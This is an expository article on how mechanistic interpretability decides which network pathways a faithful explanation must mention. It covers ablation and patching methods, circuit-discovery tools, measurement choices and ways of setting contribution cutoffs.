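# Contribution thresholds for what a faithful explanation of a neural network must mention

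## What a contribution threshold asks of an explanation

A contribution threshold is a rule for deciding which parts of a neural network an explanation of its behaviour must mention. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those units do. They want their explanations, whether in words or diagrams, to be faithful, which means matching how the network actually reached its answer.

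A neural network's answer usually comes from a great many internal pathways. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mapped the influences inside language models at the company Anthropic and found that even a short prompt can produce a map with millions of connections. After they cut a map down to its most influential parts, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remained. No explanation can include all of these, and a partial one can mislead by what it omits. Under the threshold rule, a faithful explanation must mention every pathway whose share of the effect on the answer reaches a stated cutoff.

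### The rule and the choices inside it

A component is a part of the network that an experimenter can alter on its own. A pathway is a component, or a chain of connected components, that carries influence from the input to the answer. Let *e*ᵢ be the measured effect of pathway *i*, and *T* the total effect that the analyst wants to account for. The pathway's contribution share is then *e*ᵢ / *T*, and for a cutoff τ the rule reads:

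> mention pathway *i* if *e*ᵢ / *T* ≥ τ

Suppose *T* is 4, and three pathways supply 2.4 (60%), 1.2 (30%) and 0.1 (2.5%) of it, with many tiny ones supplying the rest. The explanation must mention the first two pathways if the cutoff is 5%, and also the third if it is 2%.

An analyst has to choose three things before applying the formula: the list of pathways, the way of measuring an effect along with the total *T* to divide it by, and the cutoff τ. If the analyst counts the largest pathway above as twenty equal parts, each part has a share of 3% and all twenty fall below the 5% cutoff, although nothing in the network has changed. The choice of *T* also affects the shares. *T* could be the network's whole score or the sum of the positive effects only, and the same pathway has a different share of each.

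### Attention heads, ablation and patching

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Each layer has several attention heads, which assign weights to earlier positions in the text ("attend" to them) and copy a transformed version of the information there to the current position. Each layer also has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, which later layers take as input and which is used to compute the final logits.

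Experimenters usually measure how much a component matters by ablation, which means removing it and observing the effect. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results that way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. A single ablation removes one component and lets the rest of the network react, while a joint ablation removes several together.

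Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter replaces the component's output with its output from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so swapping outputs between them identifies the components that deal with the landmark, not those that only register an English sentence about a place.

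The swap can go in either direction. In noising, the experimenter runs the normal ("clean") prompt but gives one component its value from the other ("corrupted") prompt. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the component was necessary. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt but restores one component to its clean value. If the right answer comes back, that component was sufficient.

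Noising and denoising can disagree completely. If a component C works only when A and B both send it the right signal, noising A breaks the answer, but denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupt. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising A does no damage while B still works, and denoising A fully restores the answer. Whatever the cutoff, a threshold would therefore require an explanation to mention A under one procedure and allow it to omit A under the other.

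Path patching limits the swap further, to the route between two components, so it separates a component's direct effect from its effect through other components.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on thresholds goes back to one small task. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a prompt with the missing name. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

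Their measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to the alternatives, partly because a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't affect it, and partly because components add to logits roughly linearly. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A weakness of the logit difference is that a patch can raise it merely by lowering the wrong name's logit.

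Wang and colleagues built the reference set from the same templates, with three unrelated names in each sentence. No name repeats, so mean ablation keeps information about the grammar but erases information about which name appeared twice.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that an analyst identifies as producing a behaviour. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work back from the logits and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in 7 classes. The heads find the names in the sentence, discount the repeated one and output the remaining one.

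| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the subject to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
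| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little until an experimenter removes the name movers, then do their job |

The circuit contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues chose to study attention heads. When they removed the MLPs one at a time, only the first MLP made much difference. When they removed all the others together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. Even the lowest cutoff on attention heads would have left the MLPs out of the explanation.

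### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also set out three criteria for judging a circuit. Here *M* is the whole network, *C* is the circuit, and *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when everything outside *C* is mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** requires that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| be small, so that the circuit *C* alone performs about as well as the network *M*. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full logit difference. A smaller circuit without the negative or backup heads came within 0.1, so a good faithfulness score doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. A circuit can also score higher than the full network. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the same three criteria to a newer model, reports a set of 189 heads that reached a margin of +0.89 alone, while the intact model reached +0.55.

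**Completeness** requires an explanation to include redundant parts. If a network has two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task, an explanation that names only one is perfectly faithful even though the network uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit *C* and the network *M* to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small, where ∖ means "with these parts removed". There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search that built *K* step by step to widen the gap found one of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete by this test.

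The word also has a weaker use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, remove the circuit from the network and check that the remainder can no longer do the task. This amounts to testing only one subset, with *K* as the entire circuit.

**Minimality** excludes idle parts. For every component *v* in the circuit there must be some set *K* of other circuit components such that |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large. For example, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed. Restoring one of them, head 10 in layer 8, raises it to 1.01, so that head scores 0.77, or 22% of 3.56. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%. The analysts chose a separate *K* for each head to bring out its importance, so these percentages aren't contribution shares. A cutoff on these scores is much more lenient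 than the same cutoff on the effects of ablating one component at a time from the intact network.

A contribution threshold most directly serves the criterion of minimality. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, counts a circuit as minimal if, once everything outside it has been patched, patching any one of its components as well leaves performance at least a set amount below the intact model's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that testing components one at a time can miss unnecessary ones, because a circuit that fails whenever it loses one component may still pass when it loses several together, for example if two components cancel each other. It therefore distinguishes between circuits that fail if any single component is removed, circuits that fail if any combination of components is removed, and the smallest circuit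 that passes.

The threshold is less closely tied to the other two criteria, completeness and faithfulness. It is meant to ensure completeness by specifying what an explanation must include, but ablating pathways one at a time can miss redundant ones, such as the backup heads. Faithfulness depends on the combined effect of the omitted pathways. With a cutoff of 0.5%, an explanation could omit two hundred pathways that each contribute 0.4% and lose 80% of the effect without breaking the rule.

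### Where thresholds occur in practice

Analysts mostly encounter contribution thresholds as settings in circuit-finding software. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates the search. The user first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts, a measure, the size of the units and a threshold, τ. The program then works back from the output to the input, testing the removal of each connection and permanently discarding it if the network's predictions change by less than τ. On a task about completing dates, it kept 68 of 32,000 connections.

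The cutoff in *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) is closer to a literal share. At each point where the network adds signals together, the method assigns every incoming signal an importance, scales the importances to sum to 1, and follows only the signals above the cutoff. Ferrando and Voita used a cutoff of 0.04 to draw the routes behind "Mary" in GPT-2 small. Each share is measured at a single point, though, so a chain of three connections with shares just above 4% survives even though the product of their shares is less than 0.01%.

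| Tool | Units | Effect, and the total it is compared with | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Connections between components | Shift in the predicted probabilities; no total | Chosen by the user |
| Ferrando and Voita | Connections between token representations | Closeness to the combined signal; all signals arriving at the same point | 4% in the "Mary" example |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Features that a second network has learned to pick out | Influence on the logits; the influence of all nodes | The top nodes that jointly hold about 80% |
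| Arora and colleagues | Single neurons | Estimated contribution to the logits; the sum of the five highest logits | 0.5% |

The thresholds of 0.5% in one row and 80% in another are different kinds of quantity. Arora and colleagues judge each neuron by the size of its own contribution, whereas Ameisen and colleagues decide whether to keep a node based on how much influence the nodes ranked above it already hold.

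An explanation may still leave out neurons that pass the cutoff. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons above 0.5%, then hand-picked the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions.

A cutoff at this stage also limits what a written account can contain. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up system, groups the neurons that pass the same 0.5% cutoff and has a language model describe each group. Neurons below the cutoff never reach that model. A tester can also use a threshold to score a written explanation, by listing the factors above the cutoff and counting how many the text mentions.

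### Formal standards

The international standards body ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainable AI, in September 2025. Its scope statement covers approaches and methods for meeting the needs of different stakeholders, but sets no minimum share. The contents list of the draft that ISO (2025) circulated beforehand includes completeness among the properties of explanation needs and ablation among the methods of empirical analysis.

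American credit law has something closer to a threshold. A lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that when a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't specify what percentage of the decision a factor must account for to be "principal". It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, which is in tension with the ban on omissions whenever a fifth factor mattered as much as the fourth.

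The CFPB also lets lenders choose the measure. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. The rule covers the factors that a lender scores, such as length of residence, but not pathways inside a model. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

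## Choosing the parts to count and measuring the effect of each

With a cutoff of 5%, an explanation must mention an attention head that contributes 12% of the effect on an answer. If the analyst instead uses a second network to find six features in the head's output and counts those, and each contributes 2%, the explanation may omit all six.

Lowering the cutoff to suit the finer parts only partly solves the problem. A cutoff of 2% would bring back the six equal features, but a head may not divide evenly, and its 12% could come from one feature with 7% and ten with 0.5% each. An analyst could instead add up the features that do the same job and apply the cutoff to the group, but the result would then depend on which jobs the analyst judges to be the same. Applying the rule at both levels is safer, because the explanation must then mention a head with a large share even when none of its features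 has one.

Features with small individual effects can together account for most of a behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes circuits made of every feature whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold. On one kind of ambiguous sentence, the circuit for a Gemma model (one of Google's open language models) had a faithfulness of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match, which suggests that the full mechanism involves many more features. On another kind of ambiguous sentence, a circuit in the much smaller Pythia-70m scored 3.48. Lowering the threshold brought the scores closer to 1, but slowly and unevenly.

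### Components or connections

An analyst also has to decide whether to count components or the connections between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, then ran Conmy and colleagues' automated search three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

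Some connections appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words. When Makou and colleagues kept only these shared connections and ablated all others, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one shared connection, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with the second method than with the first. An explanation that names only components can therefore score higher because of connections that the search had discarded.

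Connections are the stricter unit, but a list of them is less stable. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same kind of words, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' test prompts as on its own. A connection that an explanation must mention after one search may therefore be missing after the next, with no loss of accuracy. The coarser account was more stable. Previous token heads feeding induction heads were already known to do such copying, and 85–100% of that mechanism was in the shared core. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. They didn't test features inside components, so it remains open whether lists of features vary in the same way.

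### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The measured effect of a part depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including which replacement value to use, which positions in the text to ablate, and whether to ablate components or connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

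Zero ablation deletes everything a component contributes, while mean ablation deletes only what varies across the reference set. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, also preserves whatever all the prompts have in common. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, zero ablation therefore tests for the parts that make the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests for the parts that determine which name it produces.

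Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known because a program called Tracr compiled it from code. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as essential. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the measured effect is zero, which is below any positive cutoff.

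Resample ablation can also add information. In a test of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, the substituted values always came from an athlete in a different sport. With everything ablated this way, the model scored 0%, while with mean ablation it scored about a third, the same as random guessing. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resample ablation. That would have been strong evidence against a claim that the circuit was complete, but the researchers who found it wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

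The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their 26 heads in GPT-2 small is just as sensitive to the method of ablation. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position in the text gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the score for the connections was much higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation.

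Like these scores for whole circuits, the measured value of a few connections depends on the type of ablation. Makou and colleagues took the connections that the search had selected for only one set of words and added them to the shared core. In Pythia-1.4b this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points under resample ablation, 14 under mean ablation and 0.4 under zero ablation. These gains differ partly because zero ablation had already reduced the larger models to near chance, which left little effect to measure. A contribution share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used.

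### Direct and total effects

Ablating a head measures its total effect, which includes the changes this causes in later components. Path patching can isolate the direct effect, the part that reaches the logits without passing through later components. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act through the name movers, so a threshold on direct effects could exclude them even though a threshold on total effects would include them. Total effects can also understate a head's contribution, because later components may compensate for the ablated head.

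The terms vary between fields. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use terms from causal mediation analysis. The "total effect" is the effect of changing the whole prompt, and the "indirect effect" is the portion that passes through one component. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the component's contribution as a share of the total effect.

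Such shares need not add up to 100%. If component A acts only through component B, and B alone determines the answer, then ablating either one removes the whole effect, so each has a share of 100%. To avoid counting the same influence twice, the analyst has to compare parts that act in parallel, not in series. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses a score called conductance, which sums to the full effect over any set of connections that is necessary and sufficient to carry the signal from input to output. If the analyst pools connections from several such sets, the sum will exceed 100% unless it is divided by a larger total, which shrinks every share.

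### Probability, logit difference and divergence

The scale used to measure the model's answer can also determine whether a pathway meets the cutoff. Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives each a 50% chance when two particular pathways are removed. Each pathway adds 2 to the logit difference in favor of the right name. The right name then has a probability of 98% with both pathways and 88% with only one. On the logit scale, each pathway accounts for 50% of their combined effect. On the probability scale, removing either one loses 10 of the 48 percentage points they add together, or 21%. With a cutoff of 25%, the explanation must therefore mention both pathways if the analyst uses logits, but neither if the analyst uses probabilities.

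A third option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved. It captures a component's effect on the probabilities of unrelated words, which the logit difference does not. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several measures.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) show how these choices interact with an actual cutoff. They restored one head at a time in a corrupted run on the task from Wang and colleagues, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They corrupted the prompts either by swapping one name for the other or by adding random noise to the model's representation of the name.

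With swapped names, the logit difference detected both negative name movers, while probability detected only one. A probability cannot fall below zero, so once the corruption has made the right name unlikely, a component has little room to lower it further. When probability was the measure, using noise instead of swapped names detected the second negative name mover but missed the one name mover and one of the three S-inhibition heads that swapped names had detected. Noise also gave one duplicate token head a negative effect, although that head normally helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend swapped words and the logit difference. But that combination found only one of the three name movers, so following their advice doesn't guarantee that the main parts pass the cutoff.

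### Averaging over prompts

Most published effects are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide a pathway that has a large effect on only a few of them. Suppose the total effect is 4 logits on each of 1,000 prompts, and one pathway supplies all 4 logits on 20 prompts and nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.08 logits, or 2% of the total, so under a 5% cutoff the explanation may omit it, even though it determines the answer on 2% of prompts. The same cutoff requires the explanation to mention a pathway that supplies 6% of the effect on every prompt but never determines the answer. An analyst explaining a single answer can avoid this problem by measuring shares on that prompt. For an explanation of general behaviour, it would help to report how often each pathway passes the cutoff as well as its average share.

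Something similar may happen when a set of prompts mixes several wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none across groups. If the groups are equally large, a connection with a share of 8% in one and none in the other averages 4%, so an explanation with a 5% cutoff may omit it for both.

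Researchers disagree about how common this is. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts for two other tasks and found that the resulting circuits overlapped more than those from redrawn samples of the original prompts. Makou and colleagues' results also show that different circuits can do the same computation. But Wu and colleagues report one case that suggests a real difference, in which a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when they patched it into another.

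The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller and colleagues instead computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, which gave a substantially higher figure. The percentages varied widely across prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

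Wu and colleagues traced extreme scores like these to the denominator. When the full model scores one answer only slightly above another, the total is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a small discrepancy into a very large percentage. On one prompt, the circuit's error relative to the total was 0.27 with 31 connections but reached about 80 with a larger circuit. Before this division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with small totals. A pathway's share can become very large for the same reason, since an effect of 0.1 is 1,000% of a total of 0.01. Dividing one average by another prevents this but hides the differences between prompts, so an analyst needs to report those separately.

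### How far a share can be trusted near the cutoff

Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary from one prompt to the next. They ablated every connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt, without approximations. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. A fast gradient-based estimate of the same effects varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

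If a pathway's share averages 5% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a single prompt could easily give 3% or 7%. An average over 100 independent prompts has a margin of error of about half a point, so a measured share of 5.3% doesn't establish that the true average is above a 5% cutoff. Distinguishing 5.1% from 5% would take about 2,500 prompts, or 10,000 or more with the gradient estimate, because its standard deviation is at least twice as large.

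Small fluctuations of this kind change which parts are listed. Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts 100 times from the same set and ran a gradient-based search on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either, was 0.561. At this overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared connections.

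More data cannot remove differences that come from the method. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, keeping the data for one task fixed and changing the search settings. One configuration kept 28 connections and another kept 10, with only 3 in both. The two circuits gave a different answer from the full model 19% and 20% of the time, so this test gave no reason to prefer either circuit.

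### Attribution patching

Measuring every effect by ablation takes a separate run of the network for each component and each prompt. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate. Let *a* be a component's output, δ the change that a patch would make to it, and *M* the measure of the answer, such as the logit difference. The true effect is

> Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)

and the estimate is

> Δ̂ = ∇*M* · δ

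Here ∇*M* is the gradient, the rate at which *M* changes as *a* starts to move. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all components at once.

The estimate would be exact if the network responded linearly to the change, but it often doesn't. If a later head already puts nearly all its attention on one name, a small change to its input makes almost no difference, but replacing the input entirely may move its attention elsewhere. The gradient reflects only the effect of the small change, so in that case the estimate is far too low. The estimate can also be misleading when positive and negative effects cancel.

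*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. Most of the error came from how the later parts of the network respond, not from the patched component itself. The paper's correction adds a second-order term, ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one.

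| Model and task | Error of the plain estimate | After one correction | After correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

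The correction works well for choosing names in two of the models but removes little of the error in recalling facts, and a single step increased the error in Pythia-410M. If true shares range from 0 to 30%, an error of 20% of that range is 6 percentage points, which is larger than a 5% cutoff. In GPT-2, a duplicate token head that ranked 7th by true effect ranked 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The same underestimate would turn a true share of 12% into 2.7%, below the cutoff.

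Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so the score is better for choosing what to check than for rejecting results.

Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that each component tends to be wrong in a similar way from one prompt to the next. Four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. Errors on a single prompt also tend to share a sign, so a few exact measurements can be used to correct the other estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this made the average error 17–26% lower than using the same computing time to measure the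 components with the largest estimates exactly.

For averages over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues used earlier prompts to learn a separate correction for each component. These corrections cut the error on recalling facts by 75–79% in two Qwen models, but raised the error on choosing names by 52% in one of them. The earlier measurements focused on components with large estimates on each prompt, so they may not have represented the typical error.

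Another approach is to take gradients at several points between the two prompts. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the component's output moves in that step, whereas the usual method weights all steps equally. Their circuits agreed across samples at least as well as the usual method's, and often better.

All these methods are designed to produce accurate estimates or stable circuits, not to decide correctly which components pass a cutoff. To decide that, an analyst should ablate the components whose estimates fall near the cutoff, along with any that the warning score flags. Checking only the largest estimates would mostly confirm components already on the list, and would miss a component with a true share of 12% but an estimate of 2.7%.

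## Setting the cutoff, and whether any number can be justified

A list of contribution shares doesn't show which contributions an explanation may leave out. Suppose ten pathways supply 30, 22, 15, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2% of the effect on an answer. Researchers use five main kinds of rule to decide which pathways to keep, and the rules give different results.

| Rule | Setting | Pathways to mention | Combined share |
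|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | Every pathway with at least 5% | 6 | 88% |
| Fixed number | The top three | 3 | 67% |
| Cumulative share | The largest pathways that together reach 80% | 5 | 83% |
| Cumulative share | The largest pathways that together reach 90% | 7 | 92% |
| Behaviour target | The smallest circuit that reproduces 80% of the behaviour | Depends on joint ablation | – |
| Statistical test | Every pathway with a larger effect than irrelevant pathways usually have | Depends on the comparison | – |

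The rules differ more when the shares are more even or more unequal. If a hundred pathways supply 1% each, a 5% cutoff requires none of them, a top-three rule requires three, which cover 3% of the effect, and an 80% rule requires eighty. If one pathway supplies 97% and three others supply 1% each, the 5% and 80% rules require only the large one, while the top-three rule also requires two trivial ones.

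### Fixed scores and fixed numbers

ACDC, the search program that Conmy and colleagues introduced, uses a fixed score. It takes a set of normal prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ, and works as follows:

1. Start with every connection in the network and sort the components from output to input.
2. Take one connection into the current component and replace its signal with the value from the corrupted prompt.
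3. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced network, and subtract the divergence from before this removal.
4. Discard the connection permanently if the increase is less than τ. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat until every connection has had its turn.

A connection's score depends on what the program has already removed. If two connections carry the same signal and either one is enough, removing the first does no damage, but removing the second then does a lot, so the program keeps whichever it tests last. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing changed the results on one of their tasks. The threshold also limits the damage only at each step, so many small losses can add up to a large one.

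Keeping a fixed number of components or connections is simpler. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with an older method that does this by scoring every attention head and keeping the top *k*. If connections are ranked instead, the top *k* may not form complete paths, and a strong connection into a component is useless unless the circuit also includes a path from that component to the output. The usual procedure therefore starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked connections that feed components already in the circuit.

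Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced this gradual selection with an optimisation program that looks for the connected set of at most *k* connections with the highest total score. The totals rose considerably, but the circuits matched the full model only slightly better, if at all, so the sum of separate scores poorly predicted what the connections did together. On the task of choosing the right name, a measure of mismatch (0 is perfect) fell from 0.041 to 0.037 in GPT-2 small and rose from 0.056 to 0.065 in Gemma-2.

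### Cumulative shares in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative share to prune their maps of influence, which they call attribution graphs. The nodes are mostly features, and the weight of each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. The procedure prunes nodes first and then edges:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value, and scale the weights of the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*.
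2. Add up the influence along routes of every length, *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Score each node by its influence on the output logits, giving more weight to likelier tokens.
4. Keep the smallest number of top-ranked nodes whose scores reach 80% of the total.
5. Recalculate the influences in the remaining graph. Score each edge by its scaled weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that reach 98% of the total.

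With these default settings, the graph typically shrinks to a tenth of its nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

Under this rule, a node with 5% of the total influence is kept in a graph where the nodes ranked above it hold 79%, but removed from one where they hold 80%. Nodes with 80% of the total influence also don't necessarily account for 80% of the effect on the answer. A route through five features adds to the scores of all five, so long routes count for more than short ones.

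### Behaviour targets

An analyst can run candidate circuits alone and look for the smallest one that reproduces enough of the behaviour, instead of adding up shares. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a search with seven targets, from 30% to 90%. For each target, the program keeps adding the component that most reduces the gap between the circuit and the full model until the gap is small enough. It then tries deleting the newly added components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit that results. Components chosen for a low target stay in the circuit for every higher one, so the search can miss a smaller circuit that omits them.

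More than one set of pathways can meet a target. If the ten shares above simply add up, the four largest pathways supply 76%, and adding any one of the pathways with 7%, 5% or 4% is enough to reach 80%. The target requires one of these three but doesn't determine which, so a rule about what an explanation must mention needs a further condition, such as preferring the largest.

### Statistical tests

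A statistical test compares a pathway's effect with the effects of pathways that shouldn't matter. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had to create such pathways because nobody knows in advance which ones are irrelevant. They extended the circuit with a random route from input to output, removed one of the new connections, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gave them a range of score changes to expect from removing irrelevant connections.

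Shi and colleagues start by assuming that a connection in the circuit has a larger effect than 90% of the random ones, and they call the connection unnecessary if the evidence against this is strong enough. Testing many connections at a 5% error rate would produce many false alarms, so they divide the 5% by the number of connections tested. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 connections in the name-completion circuit, so testing all of them would require an error rate of about 0.005% for each.

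Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two from compiled networks passed, as did two from small transformers, one for continuing repeated text and one for documenting Python functions. The two from GPT-2 small failed. One was the name-completion circuit, and the other completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the name-completion circuit and 50% from the other with little effect on faithfulness.

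They also tested each circuit as a whole. The strictest test requires the circuit and the full model to each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, and none of the four circuits from trained models passed. Another test requires the rest of the network to have no information about the task once the circuit is removed, and only the circuit for repeated text passed. The circuits did better when compared with random ones. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. These results show that the chosen parts are special as a group, but not that each part belongs in the circuit.

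How many of the ten pathways pass depends on the comparison group. Seven pass if irrelevant pathways rarely exceed 3.5%, but only four pass if noise raises that limit to 8%.

### Whether anything can supply the number

In some networks, the exact cutoff makes no difference because there is a clean division between the parts that matter and the parts that don't. When Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to two networks compiled with Tracr, using zero ablation, it recovered the known circuit perfectly at any positive threshold. Trained language models rarely have such a division, so a cutoff of 5% is more open to the charge that there is no reason to choose it over 4% or 6%. A fifth of the connections in the published name-completion circuit turned out to be dispensable, despite the careful manual work that produced it.

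An analyst can instead justify the number by the purpose of the explanation, which lies outside the network. Let *c* be the burden of reading about one more pathway, and *L* the harm from leaving out a pathway that carries the whole effect. If the harm of an omission is proportional to the pathway's share *s* of the effect, the explanation should mention the pathway when *sL* ≥ *c*, which gives a cutoff of *c*/*L*. The cutoff is 5% if missing the whole cause would be 20 times as bad as reading about one more pathway, and 2% if it would be 50 times as bad.

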